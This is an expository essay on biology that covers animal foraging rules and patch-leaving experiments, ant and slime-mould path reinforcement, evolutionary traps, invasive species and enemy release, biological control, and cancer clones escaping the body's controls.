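When rules are copied, selection makes some more common than others, which a count of the possible rules doesn't show. In a hypothetical population of Pac-Man players who inherit their settings, where only survivors leave offspring, settings that lead to death disappear after one generation, whether they make up two in six of the possibilities or 99 in 100. If the advantage is weaker and new variants arise at random, the proportion of possible rules that have the advantage can affect how quickly they spread. A rule with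 a 10% advantage takes about 96 generations to grow from 1% to 99% of a population, but only about 41 if it starts at two thirds.

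## Experiments on foraging animals and insect colonies

Models show how much food an animal could gain by following a simple rule. Experimenters have tested how close real animals come to that amount, and in a few cases have worked out which rule the animal follows. Most experimenters compare how long an animal stays in a patch of food with the time that Charnov's marginal value theorem predicts.

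Animals often adjust how long they stay at a food patch in the predicted direction. *Optimal foraging* (King and Marshall) describes a classic experiment in which great tits stayed longer at patches of mealworms when travel between patches took longer. But *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior* (Carmel and Ben-Haim, 2005) reports that the tits' average stay matched the predicted length in only five trials and was 20 to 50% longer than predicted in seven others.

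This error is typical. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, surveyed 26 studies that allowed a numerical comparison with the theorem's predictions. The animals' stays differed from the prediction in 23 studies. They mostly stayed too long in 19, mostly left too early in two, and erred both ways about equally in two. Random mistakes would have been about equally common in both directions, so the theorem probably leaves out something that matters to animals. However, animals may lose little food through these mistakes. The forager in the worked example lost under 4% of its best intake by staying for 30 seconds instead of 20.

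Nonacs suggests that animals stay longer in a patch because, besides collecting food, they have to avoid predators, feed young or find mates. The best balance depends on how much energy they have stored. He simulated foragers in a habitat where predators lay in wait in some patches. The longer a forager had been in a patch unharmed, the safer the patch was likely to be, and each move to a new patch carried a 5% risk of death. Foragers that maximized their intake survived about 21% as long as foragers that took account of danger and their own reserves. When the danger was constant and moving added no risk, the intake maximizers survived 98% as long as the others.

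The safer foragers also carried 15 to 25% less stored energy than the intake maximizers. Nonacs had not made heavier animals easier to catch, so they stored less only because they avoided dangerous foraging. Predators can therefore limit how much an animal accumulates even if they never catch it. This explanation is harder to apply to the survey's laboratory studies, which had no predators. The animals may have been following rules that evolved among predators, but the length of their stays is not enough to confirm that.

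### Enough food instead of the most food

Carmel and Ben-Haim offer a rival explanation, in which an animal tries to be as sure as possible of getting enough. They call this robust satisficing. The animal has an estimate of how fast it will gain food if it stays and another for if it moves, and either could be wrong. It picks the option that would still meet its needs under the largest error. If it needs an amount G over a remaining time t, the largest proportional error that each option can tolerate is

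staying: 1 − G / (g₀t)

moving: 1 − (G + c) / (g₁t)

where g₀ and g₁ are the estimated rates of gain in the current patch and elsewhere, and c is the energy cost of the move.

Suppose an animal has 100 minutes left, expects to gain 4 units of energy a minute where it is and 5 elsewhere, and would use 50 units to move. Moving has the higher expected net gain, 450 units against 400. But if the animal needs only 100 units, it can get enough by staying even if the real rate of gain is 75% below its estimate, whereas if it moves, the rate can be at most 70% below. If it needs 300 units, the rate can be up to 30% below the estimate if it moves, but only 25% below if it stays. An animal with modest needs should therefore stay longer than the theorem predicts.

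Carmel and Ben-Haim counted 19 of 26 studies as fitting robust satisficing, four as fitting the theorem and three as fitting neither. This adds little independent support, because 24 of the 26 were already in Nonacs's survey. Any theory that predicts long stays would also fit the same 19 studies. Carmel and Ben-Haim could not measure how much food the animals needed, although their prediction depends on it. A better test would vary that need, as one experiment in Nonacs's survey nearly did. Blue jays that had eaten beforehand overstayed by more than those that had not. Robust satisficing predicts this result, but so does Davidson and El Hady's assumption that extra food is worth less to a well-fed animal.

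Other researchers have proposed that animals stay longer to learn how good a patch is. Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, tested this with four rats, which made 578 visits to two arenas where food pellets arrived more and more slowly. One schedule was less predictable. It delivered twice as many pellets at a time but half as often, so the average was the same but took longer to learn. The best stay was 89 seconds when travel took 5 seconds and 147 seconds when it took 30. The rats overstayed in every condition, but they never stayed longer on the less predictable schedule, and they overstayed more as they gained experience. Both findings are evidence against the learning explanation, at least in these rats. In similar experiments with mice, macaques and people, stays became shorter with experience.

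Not every forager stays too long, and no single explanation covers all of the following cases. *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* reports that rats overstayed when travel delays were short but left too early when the delays were long. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, people overstayed but gerbils did not, even though the experimenters had warned the people that searching for every last reward would hurt their results. In another study in Nonacs's survey, great tits left rich patches too early and poor ones too late, as Kilpatrick and colleagues predict for a forager that cannot tell how good a patch is.

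### Experiments that identify the rule

In *Patch leaving decision rules and the Marginal Value Theorem*, Wajnberg, Fauvergue and Pons (2000) used *Trichogramma brassicae*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs inside moth eggs, to study what makes an animal leave a patch. They gave each of 121 females one patch of nine moth eggs. Nine, six, three or none of the eggs in a patch were healthy, and another wasp had already attacked the rest. An attack on a healthy egg produced an adult wasp about 86% of the time, compared with 5% for an egg that another female had attacked the day before.

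None of these females had encountered a moth egg before, yet they stayed longer in patches with more healthy eggs. Just before they left, they were producing offspring at statistically similar rates in all four kinds of patch, as the theorem predicts. The researchers then estimated how each event changed a wasp's chance of leaving in the next moment. Each time a wasp laid in a healthy egg, this chance was multiplied by 0.78, so five layings reduced it to about 29% of its starting level. Each time she rejected a healthy egg, it was multiplied by 1.22.

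To see which responses mattered, Wajnberg and colleagues simulated the experiment 200 times. With the real rule, the final rates of reproduction showed no significant difference between patches in 109 runs. When they reversed the effect of laying, so that each egg made the wasp more likely to leave, only one run showed no significant difference. Reversing either response to rejected eggs made little difference. The test is imperfect, because a difference can exist without being statistically significant, but the fall from 109 runs to one shows that the pattern depends mainly on the response to laying. A wasp can thus follow the theorem's pattern on its first patch without knowing anything about other patches.

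Foragers need different responses to different distributions of food. According to *Foraging responses of bumble bees to rewardless floral patches*, wild bumblebees visited about as many aconite flowers in patches without nectar as in normal patches. The bees moved frequently between flower stalks but did not leave the area sooner. Nectar varied greatly between flowers on the same plant, so an empty flower was poor evidence that its neighbours were empty.

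Even a well-identified rule need not make an animal leave at the same moment every time. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed data from two groups of people, 39 and 29 strong, and from eight rats. They modelled the chance of leaving at each step as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(c + Br)),

where r is the current reward and B and c are constants for a given forager and environment. With a positive B, the chance of leaving rises as the reward falls. This partly random rule was enough to explain why the same forager left identical patches at different times.

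### Colonies that forage without a leader

An ant colony can adjust its foraging even though no ant knows how much food the colony has or needs. Deborah Gordon and her colleagues have studied how red harvester ants do this in the deserts of the American Southwest. The ants collect scattered seeds, and their foraging depends on a simple feedback process:

1. A forager leaves the nest and usually searches until it finds a seed. Its trip is short when seeds are plentiful.
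2. It carries the seed back to a chamber near the nest entrance, where other foragers are waiting.
3. The waiting ants touch it with their antennae and smell both its body and the seed. Frequent contacts of this kind prompt them to leave.
4. When returning ants become scarce, fewer waiting ants go out.

Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012) modelled this process in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*. In the model, each ant that returns with food raises the rate at which others leave, and each departure lowers it. The rate also declines steadily with time, down to a fixed minimum. The model reproduced the main features of field experiments in which the researchers had changed the rate at which foragers returned. Greene, Pinter-Wollman and Gordon (2013) separated the cue from the ants by dropping small glass beads into nests. Beads that carried both the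 body odour of foragers and the odour of seeds stimulated foraging, although they brought no food.

This feedback could make foraging grow quickly, but extra foraging is worth less in the desert because ants lose water while they search in dry air, and they get water from the seeds they eat. Gordon (2013), in *The rewards of restraint in the collective regulation of foraging by harvester ant colonies*, found that colonies that cut back their foraging more on dry days had more offspring colonies. Offspring colonies also resembled their parent colonies in which days they cut back. In this population, selection therefore favoured a rule that sometimes reduced the food collected, because colonies that followed it produced more colonies that followed it too.

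Other ants find short routes by leaving scent on the ground. Suppose that a bridge with a short and a long branch connects a nest to food. The first ants choose at random, but those on the short branch return sooner, so scent builds up there faster. Later ants tend to follow the stronger scent and add to it. Deneubourg and colleagues (1990) tested Argentine ants on a bridge with two equal branches and described their choices with the formula

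P = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ],

where P is the chance that the next ant takes branch A, and A and B are the numbers of ants that have already used each branch. The ants' behaviour fitted values of about 20 for k and 2 for n. After 100 ants have used branch A and 20 have used branch B, the next ant takes A with a probability of 90%, which is higher than the 83% share that A already has. In Pólya's urn, by contrast, the chance of drawing a colour only equals its current share. The ants' response therefore turns a small lead into near-total dominance, even when neither branch is better.

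The same response can keep a colony on a bad route. Goss and colleagues (1989) found that most ants took the short branch when both were open from the start. When the researchers added the short branch half an hour after the long one, most ants kept to the long one. According to the formula, if 100 ants have used the old branch and none the new one, the next ant has a less than 3% chance of trying the new branch. Beckers and colleagues (1990) found that black garden ant colonies similarly kept exploiting a weak sugar solution after a richer one became available nearby.

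Ants may also keep following a trail that leads to no food. Army ants are almost blind and follow the scent of the ants ahead. If a column loses the main trail and crosses its own path, the ants may walk in a circle, and each lap strengthens the scent. In 1921, the naturalist William Beebe described a circle about 365 metres around. The ants walked for two days, and most died.

Slime mould has a version of local reinforcement that is less likely to get stuck. *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell that spreads out as a network of tubes. In 2000, Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth let it fill a maze with food at two points, and it withdrew from the dead ends and usually kept a tube along the shortest route. Tero and colleagues later modelled how this could happen. Tubes that carry more fluid widen, and those that carry less shrink. If two tubes connect the same points, the pressure difference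 p between their ends is the same, and the flow through each is

Q = Dp / L,

where L is the tube's length and D measures how easily fluid passes through it. Suppose that D changes at the rate Q − D. Each tube's proportional growth rate is then p/L − 1, which is always higher for the shorter tube. The shorter tube wins even if it starts out much narrower. If widening responds more than proportionally to flow, however, a long tube with a large enough head start can win, much as an old ant trail does.

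### Evolutionary traps

In an evolutionary trap, a once useful cue leads an animal to a harmful choice because the environment has changed. *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013) explains that the change can make a poor option more attractive, make an attractive option worse, or do both. An animal that prefers the poor option loses more than one that merely fails to avoid it.

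To demonstrate a trap, researchers must measure which habitat animals prefer and how well they fare there. Robertson and Hutto (2007) measured this in the olive-sided flycatcher, a North American bird that nests in forests opened up by fire. Selective logging creates a similar mixture of openings and standing trees. The birds preferred logged forest to burned forest, but their nests succeeded about half as often there. If flycatchers keep moving into logged forest, they may occupy more land while producing fewer young.

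An adaptation that at first helps a population can also trap it later. Singer and Parmesan (2018) studied an isolated population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly on a Nevada ranch, where caterpillars survived better on an introduced weed than on their traditional host plant. Over several decades, the butterflies evolved to depend entirely on the weed. When cattle grazing stopped, tall grass shaded and cooled the weed, and the population died out. Selection had favoured the new preference while grazing continued, but it could not prepare the butterflies for grazing to stop.

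An animal can learn to escape some traps, but only if it survives its mistakes and can connect them with the cue. Greggor and colleagues (2019) explain in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* that learning is difficult when the harm comes long after the choice. A flycatcher that loses its nest weeks after settling, for example, may have little chance to learn which feature of the forest was responsible.

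Most experiments on foraging rules also prevent gains from compounding. The experimenter refills the patches, fixes the number of animals and keeps predators out, so a rat that eats more pellets does not have more offspring. Researchers can identify a rule and measure how much food it yields over minutes or hours. Whether that food leads to a larger population or more territory depends on survival, breeding and limits imposed by other species, which researchers can measure only in populations that are free to grow.

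## Field studies of invasive species: the same behaviour with fewer checks

When people carry a species to a new region, its gains can compound in a way that laboratory experiments usually prevent. It arrives with the habits it had at home, but the predators, parasites and competitors that limited it there may be missing. Most introduced species stay rare or die out, but a few, which ecologists call invasive, multiply until they dominate whole landscapes. Comparing an invader with its relatives at home is a rough test of what happens when behaviour stays the same and the checks on it weaken, because the climate, the food and the mix of founding individuals usually change as well.

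The best-known explanation of invasions is the enemy release hypothesis. Heger, Jeschke and colleagues (2024) define it in *Hypothesis Description* as the claim that lower pressure from enemies in the new region contributes to a species' success there. Enemies include predators, plant-eaters, parasites and diseases. If the hypothesis is right, an invader doesn't have to do anything new. For example, a weed could make as many seeds as its ancestors did and still spread because more of its seedlings survive.

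### Four links in a chain

*Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* describes how release could work in plants. A plant that escapes its specialized insects and diseases can put into growth and seeds what it used to spend on defence. The full explanation has four links:

1. The species leaves enemies behind.
2. It therefore suffers less damage.
3. Its members survive longer or leave more offspring.
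4. Its population grows.

Any link can fail even if the ones before it hold. Losing an enemy makes little difference if that enemy did little harm at home, and experiments that exclude enemies suggest that this is often the case for land plants, though less often for marine organisms and freshwater plants. Extra seeds may not enlarge the population either. If a seedling can take root only where an old plant has died, most of the extra seeds will die young.

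Zeng, Schembri and colleagues (2023), in *How strong is enemy release?*, compiled 691 measurements of release in plants, animals and algae. On average, introduced populations faced 30% of the enemy pressure that the same species faced at home, and 57% of the pressure on closely related natives in the new region. In 36% of the comparisons, however, the introduced population was under more pressure. Release was strong when researchers had counted the kinds of enemy, weaker when they had measured damage, and not statistically significant when they had measured fitness. A non-significant average does not prove that fitness is unchanged, but the evidence that introduced populations face fewer kinds of enemy is much stronger than the evidence that their fitness improves.

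Studies of the second link, from fewer enemies to less damage, conflict sharply. In *The great escape*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023) studied 16 plant species native to Europe and widespread in Australia. They examined 11,600 leaves at five European and seven Australian sites, estimating by eye how much of each leaf plant-eaters had removed or damaged. The plants suffered 6.55 times as much damage in Europe. All 16 species were more damaged there, and the difference was statistically significant for half of the species individually.

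A large proportional drop in insect damage can save a plant little leaf area. If insects eat 7% of a plant's leaves in Europe and 1% in Australia, damage has fallen sevenfold, but the plant has saved only 6% of its leaf area. How much that helps the plant depends on how strongly leaf area limits its growth.

Galmán, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Global Study of Plant‐Herbivore Interactions Reveals Similar Patterns of Herbivory*, found no release from herbivores. Their network surveyed 788 populations of 504 plant species on six continents, usually examining 60 plants in each population. Average damage was 5% in native species, 5% in invasive ones, and 6% in non-native species that had not become invasive. Most of these comparisons were between different species, which might hide changes within a species, but ten species surveyed in both their native and introduced ranges showed no difference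 either. The choice of species and regions may explain the disagreement. For example, many insects that eat European plants may never have crossed the ocean to Australia.

Xirocostas and colleagues also found no relationship between how much release a species had and how much land it occupied. If release drove the spread of these plants, the species with the most release should occupy the most land. Species that had arrived earlier did occupy more land, which suggests that time to spread mattered more than release. With only 16 species, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of release.

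A species can also lose its helpers when it moves. *Introduced species shed friends as well as enemies* reports that plants had 2.6 times as many flower visitors in their native range as in their introduced range. The ratio for plant-eaters was larger, at 5.8, so the move may have helped the plants on balance. But the two ratios are in different units, and a plant that cannot set seed without a particular bee would gain little from undamaged leaves.

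### The species that fail to spread

Most research on enemy release starts from species that have already succeeded. Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004) limited their review to introduced species that had become abundant or widespread. That makes it hard to tell a cause of success from something common to all introduced species. Suppose 1,000 species arrive in a country, half lose most of their enemies, and 100 become invasive for unrelated reasons. An ecologist who examines only the invaders will find that about 50 of them lost most of their enemies. These will look like examples of enemy release, even though the loss didn't help them invade.

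Ivison, van Kleunen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Native, Non-Naturalised Plants Suffer Less Herbivory Than Native Plants*, surveyed leaf damage on 2,752 species in 15 European botanical gardens, which hold many introduced plants that have never established themselves in the wild. Compared with native species, the clearest reduction in damage was in non-native species that had not established themselves, while established non-natives suffered about as much damage as natives. The two non-native groups did not differ clearly when compared directly. If release from herbivores had allowed plants to establish themselves, the established species should have had the least damage, but release may still have helped them early on. Plants that spread may gather new enemies as they become common, and a survey long after their arrival would miss that early benefit.

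Ecologists disagree about how often introductions succeed. In the 1990s, Mark Williamson popularized the tens rule, according to which about one in ten introduced species establishes a lasting population and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. But Jeschke and Strayer (2005) found that among mammals, birds and freshwater fish that people had moved between Europe and North America, about half succeeded at each step. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, reviewed six leading hypotheses and found less support for the tens rule than for enemy release.

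Jeschke and Pyšek later proposed replacing the rule with a success rate of about 50% per step for vertebrates and 25% for other organisms. At those rates, 1,000 introductions would produce 250 invasive vertebrates, or about 60 invasive species of other kinds. Even by the highest of these estimates, most introduced species don't become invasive. The counts depend on how "invasive" is defined, because a species can spread widely without becoming a pest. The published success rates are also probably too high, because people notice a species that takes over a river but may never record one that died within a year.

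### Rival explanations

Some invaders may succeed because they were always unusually voracious. Faria, Cuthbert and colleagues, in *Non-native species have higher consumption rates than their native counterparts*, combined 52 studies that compared how fast non-native and native animals ate the same food. For many animals, the amount eaten in a given time follows the curve

C = aN / (1 + ahN),

where N is the density of food, a is the attack rate, and h is the time it takes to handle one item. When food is scarce, the attack rate matters most. When food is plentiful, handling time sets a ceiling of 1/h.

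The non-native animals had a higher maximum feeding rate. The average difference is given as 70% in the paper's abstract, but the pooled log ratio of 0.285 in its results equals a difference of about 33%, with a plausible range of roughly 11 to 60%. Their attack rates were not significantly higher, so the advantage appears mainly where food is abundant. Most of the evidence comes from freshwater animals, and experimenters usually offered them only one kind of food. Faria and colleagues also think that researchers tended to pick species already known to cause harm, so the difference may not hold for introduced species in general. A high appetite also doesn't rule out enemy release, because an animal that has lost its parasites may eat more.

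Alien plants may also do better where the native plants compete poorly. In a large outdoor pot experiment, ecologists grew 14 alien plant species that occur in Germany, seven common there and seven rare. The aliens grew less when they shared a pot with a native plant, particularly one from a species that has established widely elsewhere in the world. However, competition held back both the common and the rare aliens, so sensitivity to competition does not explain why some became common.

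People often disturb land at the same time as they bring in new species, and the disturbance may harm native species more than the newcomers do. King and Tschinkel (2008) separated the two effects by adding colonies of the red fire ant to some plots of Florida forest and ploughing or mowing others. Ploughing alone greatly reduced the native ants. Fire ants did better on disturbed plots and did not invade undisturbed forest on their own, so disturbance removed a check on their spread in this forest.

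The number of attempts also matters. If each introduction has an independent chance p of founding a population, the chance that at least one of n introductions succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each introduction of a species has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 64%. Veltman, Nee and Crawley (1996) found that the effort people had put into releasing a bird species in New Zealand was the best predictor of whether it became established. A species that people like to transport can therefore seem naturally good at invading.

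In *When the novelty wears off*, Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025) depart furthest from the enemy release explanation. They argue that release often fades, sometimes within 50 years, as the plants' old enemies arrive and local ones adapt. The plants Xirocostas and colleagues studied are an exception, because they still showed release after more than a century in Australia. According to Dickie and colleagues, many successful invaders carry heavy loads of enemies but dominate anyway because they grow fast, and those enemies can spread to slower-growing native plants.

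A standard model of populations shows why. Suppose a plant population of size N would grow at the rate rN(1 − N/K) if left alone, where r is its growth rate when rare and K is the largest population the land can support. Each of P enemies removes a further aN. The population is steady when

N = K(1 − aP/r),

and it disappears once P exceeds r/a, however large K is. Let a be 0.01 for both plants. A native with r = 0.5 disappears when there are more than 50 enemies, while an invader with r = 2 survives until there are 200. If the invader feeds enough enemies to keep their number at 100, it stays at half its maximum population and the native dies out, even though the two plants never compete for light or soil.

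Under this mechanism, the invader still has no unified intent, but an enemy that limits it also removes its rivals. *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems* (Thakur, Gu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 775 studies and found that invasive plants reduce native plant diversity more the longer they have been present. This is consistent with such a process, but simple spread over time would produce the same pattern.

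### Argentine ants

The Argentine ant comes from the Paraná River basin in South America, and trade has carried it to most of the warmer parts of the world. As is common among ants, its workers tolerate ants that smell like their own colony and attack ants that do not. The smell comes from a mixture of waxy chemicals on the body.

In South America, neighbouring ant nests often cooperate, but such a group usually extends a few hundred metres at most before it meets hostile ants. In California, one colony stretches about 900 kilometres. Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002) described a colony in southern Europe that runs 6,000 kilometres, from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain. Workers from distant nests of the same colony do not fight when researchers put them together.

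Argentine ants benefit when their nests do not fight each other. Holway, Suarez and Case (1998) kept pairs of nests in the laboratory, some from the same colony and some from hostile ones. The nests that did not fight lost fewer workers, foraged more and grew larger. At high densities, Argentine ants displace most native ant species from food and nest sites. A worker responds to the smell of the ant in front of it without knowing how far its colony extends, and the colony's size depends on how many nests happen to share that smell.

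The ants reached much of their territory because people repeatedly introduced them to new places. On their own they spread slowly, because young queens walk to a new site with a group of workers instead of flying off to found nests. Suarez, Holway and Case (2001) estimated that a colony advances at most about 150 metres a year this way, while transport by people spreads the species roughly a thousand times faster.

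Researchers disagree about how so many nests came to smell alike. Tsutsui and colleagues (2000) proposed that the few ants that founded the Californian population had little genetic diversity, so their descendants could no longer tell each other apart. Giraud and colleagues found that the European ants had lost only a little genetic diversity, and proposed that selection removed the rarer smells. If 90% of nests share a smell, a nest with that smell meets a hostile neighbour one time in ten, while a nest with a rarer smell may meet one nine times in ten. Fighting would then remove the nests with rarer smells. The first explanation requires only chance in which ants founded the population, while the second involves differential selection in favour of whichever smell is already common.

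In both accounts, the missing check is other Argentine ants. That check partly remains near San Diego, where workers from different large colonies still fight at the borders of their territories. Drought is another check. When Menke and Holway (2006) irrigated dry plots in southern California, Argentine ants became more numerous, and their numbers fell again after the water stopped. Cooling and colleagues (2012) revisited sites in New Zealand where the ants had once been established and found that the population had collapsed at 40% of them, but did not determine the cause.

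### Cane toads

After people introduce a species, selection can shape what happens next, as it did with the cane toad. In 1935, the Queensland sugar industry imported about 100 toads from Hawaii and released their offspring to eat beetles that damage sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia. Many native predators could not limit them because the toad is an evolutionary trap: it looks like an edible frog but is poisonous enough to kill a quoll, a cat-sized marsupial.

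The toads' range expanded by about 10 kilometres a year at first and by more than 50 kilometres a year by the early 2000s. Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2006) caught toads as the invasion reached a site near Darwin. The first to arrive had longer legs for their size than later arrivals, and toads with longer legs moved farther. Toads from long-settled areas had shorter legs than those at the invasion front.

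The acceleration can come from a process called spatial sorting:

1. Toads differ in how far they travel, and their offspring partly inherit the difference.
2. The fastest toads reach new ground first, so each finds mostly other fast toads to mate with.
3. Their offspring vary around a higher average, and the fastest of those form the next front.

Suppose the toads at the front travel 20 kilometres a year and their offspring travel between 15 and 25. A year later the toads that travel 25 kilometres are the farthest out, and they breed with one another. The front speeds up, although no toad has tried to extend the range.

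Sorting can happen even if fast and slow toads have the same number of offspring, so that the covariance in the Price equation is zero for the population as a whole. Ordinary selection may add to the effect, since the first toads to arrive find more food and fewer competitors. A shared environment could also make all the toads at the front faster, even if speed were not inherited. To test this, Phillips, Brown and Shine (2010) bred toads from different parts of the range, raised the offspring under the same conditions and tracked them. The offspring of toads from the front moved faster than those of toads from long-settled areas, which points to a genetic difference.

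Enemy release recurs as the front advances, because a lungworm that came to Australia with the toads lags a few years behind them. However, Brown and colleagues (2007) found spinal arthritis in about 10% of large adult toads near the front, and attributed it to the strain of rapid invasion. Once the front has passed, toads benefit less from speed, and selection may begin to favour slower ones.

The cane toad fits the idea of unchanged behaviour with fewer checks only at the start of its invasion, because spreading changed the toads. Moving at the founders' rate, they would have taken several times as long to cross the same distance. A researcher who studied only the founders in 1935 would therefore have underestimated the invasion.

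### Restoring a check

Comparing species across regions makes it hard to separate causes. Classical biological control is closer to an experiment because it introduces an invader's enemies from its native range and changes little else. Xirocostas and colleagues cite analyses in which control agents reduced the mass and reproduction of weeds by more than 80%, but they also note failures around the world. Researchers may study successful projects more than failed ones, so the typical effect could be smaller.

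One of the earliest successes involved the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia. It reached California around 1868 and was destroying the state's citrus groves by the 1880s. In Australia it was rarely a serious pest. The entomologist Albert Koebele went there in 1888 to look for its natural enemies and sent back the vedalia beetle, a small ladybird that feeds on the scale. Growers in Los Angeles started with 129 beetles under a tent over an infested orange tree. The beetles multiplied, people carried them from grove to grove, and within about a year the scale had stopped being a major pest.

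The beetle also follows a local rule. It eats scale insects and lays its eggs among them, without any representation of the state's citrus harvest. Its numbers rise and fall with the scale's, so the check strengthens as the invader multiplies. Koebele and the growers had a plan, but they needed it only to move the beetle to a place where its ordinary behaviour would control the scale.

Citrus growers in California's San Joaquin Valley accidentally provided a further test in the 1940s when they began spraying DDT, which killed the beetles but did little harm to the scale. The scale had been scarce for more than fifty years, yet it quickly became a serious pest again. Its numbers fell once growers changed their spraying and the beetles returned.

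## Pathology and genetics of cancer: cells that escape the body's controls

A cancer cell arises among the body's controls and escapes them through changes in its genes, whereas an invasive species usually escapes its natural checks by moving away from them. The cancer cell's descendants can take over space, nutrients and blood supply at the body's expense, although each cell responds only to its own chemistry and immediate surroundings.

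Most cells in an animal divide only when signals from nearby cells permit it, and many never divide again. These cells still help pass on their genes, because the body's eggs or sperm carry nearly identical ones. A mutation can break this arrangement by letting a cell leave more descendants inside the body, even as it harms the body as a whole. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) calls this cheating. The term means that a cell breaks a shared rule and gains a reproductive advantage over other cells, and it doesn't imply that the cell has a strategy.

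### Six forms of cooperation among cells

Aktipis and colleagues named five forms of cooperation that a complex body needs, which they call the foundations of multicellularity. *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) added a sixth, staying close together.

| Foundation | What healthy cells do | How cancer cells break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on division | Divide only when signals permit | Divide without permission |
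| Controlled death | Die when damaged or surplus | Survive |
| Division of labour | Mature into a specialized type | Stay immature or lose their specialization |
| Sharing of resources | Take what the common supply delivers | Use more and attract extra blood vessels |
| Upkeep of surroundings | Maintain the supporting tissue and clear waste | Dissolve the supporting tissue and release acid |
| Proximity (added in 2025) | Stay with their own tissue | Detach and settle elsewhere |

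The sixth foundation accounts for metastasis, the spread of cancer to distant organs, which had fitted awkwardly under the other five. It also helps to explain why bodies need ways of removing cells that cheat. Cells fixed in a tissue can't drift away from a neighbour that takes too much, the way a free-living microbe can.

Aktipis and colleagues searched the literature on animals, plants, fungi and algae, which evolved complex bodies separately, and found cancer-like growths in every group. In each, cells multiplied or survived when they should not have, and failed to specialize properly. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers counted a growth as cancer-like if its cells multiplied and specialized abnormally. More informatively, they found reports of cells taking extra resources or damaging their surroundings only in animals and plants, though few people have looked for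 this in fungi and algae.

Breaking a rule doesn't always help the cell that breaks it. Maley and colleagues point out that many of the genes behind cooperation descend from genes that helped single-celled ancestors survive. When food is short, for example, a healthy cell stops dividing and so avoids damage, while many cancer cells keep dividing. Chemotherapy kills dividing cells, so some researchers combine it with fasting to protect the healthy ones.

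### How a clone becomes a tumour

A clone is a group of cells descended from one cell, and cancer develops as some clones outgrow others. The standard account has five steps:

1. A cell's DNA changes because of a copying error or damage from something like sunlight or tobacco smoke. Most changes do nothing to growth, but a driver mutation makes the cell multiply faster or survive longer.
2. The mutant cell leaves slightly more dividing descendants than its neighbours do.
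3. Its clone spreads and displaces other cells.
4. A cell in the clone acquires a second driver mutation and starts a faster-growing clone within the first, and so on.
5. Some descendants break through the membrane beneath the tissue and invade their surroundings. A few may travel to other organs.

The second step needs only a small bias towards cells that keep dividing. In the lining of the oesophagus, a division produces on average one cell that will divide again and one that will mature and fall away, so the number of dividing cells stays level. If a mutation raises the average number that will divide again from 1 to 1.02, the mutant's clone will contain about 1,000 dividing cells on average after 350 rounds of division, although many clones die out early by chance.

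A larger clone is more likely to acquire the next mutation because each of its cells could acquire it. If a driver mutation occurs in one division per million, a single cell has a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring it when it next divides, but a clone of 10,000 cells has a chance of about 1% if each cell divides once. If a cancer needs three further mutations, and the clone at each stage is ten times larger than it would otherwise have been, the chance of getting all three rises about a thousandfold. Martincorena (2019), in *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues*, argues that whatever keeps clones small may therefore be an important protection against cancer.

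A growing tumour soon needs more oxygen than can seep in from its edges. Healthy cells that run short of oxygen, such as those in a healing wound, release signals that make nearby blood vessels grow. Tumour cells carry the same genes and release the same signals, but a tumour doesn't heal as a wound does, so the vessels keep growing. The tumour gains a blood supply because each cell reacts to its own shortage in a way that evolved to serve the body.

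A tumour can come to evade the immune system as immune cells kill off the tumour cells they recognize. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and immune cells kill those that display abnormal ones. A tumour cell with a mutation that stops this display may survive while its neighbours die, and its descendants inherit the mutation. Two genes involved in the display, *HLA-A* and *B2M*, are often mutated in head and neck cancers. But *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025) found no clear sign that mutations in these genes help cells spread in the healthy lining of the mouth. The mutations seem to help only later, perhaps once a clone has changed enough for immune cells to attack it.

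Cheating can also favour cells that move. When cells use up the oxygen and nutrients around them, mobile cells do better than those that stay. In Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It*, Aktipis describes a computer model in which higher consumption led to the evolution of more mobile cells. This may be one reason tumours invade, though the evidence comes mainly from models.

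Cancer cells may also begin to cooperate with each other. They can produce growth signals that their neighbours use, and they often travel in groups. Aktipis cites a study in which clusters of tumour cells in the blood were 23 to 50 times as likely as single cells to start a new tumour. Clusters that hold together and share signals may start more new tumours than clusters that do not, so this cooperation does not require any cell to represent the tumour either.

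### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

Until about 2015, researchers could rarely detect mutations carried by only a few cells. Since then, sequencing has shown that the early steps towards cancer are common in healthy people. Martincorena describes a study of skin from four donors aged 55 to 73, in which about one cell in four had a driver mutation. In the oesophagus, mutant clones covered most of the lining by middle age. In most middle-aged and older donors, more than 30% of oesophageal cells had mutations in the gene *NOTCH1*, and 5 to 20% had mutations in *TP53*, which normally stops damaged cells from multiplying.

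Lawson and colleagues extended this work to 1,042 volunteers, who mailed in cheek swabs. The researchers used a method accurate enough to detect a mutation in a single molecule of DNA, and found about 62,000 driver mutations. In older people, 10 to 20% of the cells had at least one. Most of the clones were tiny, and almost none will become cancer.

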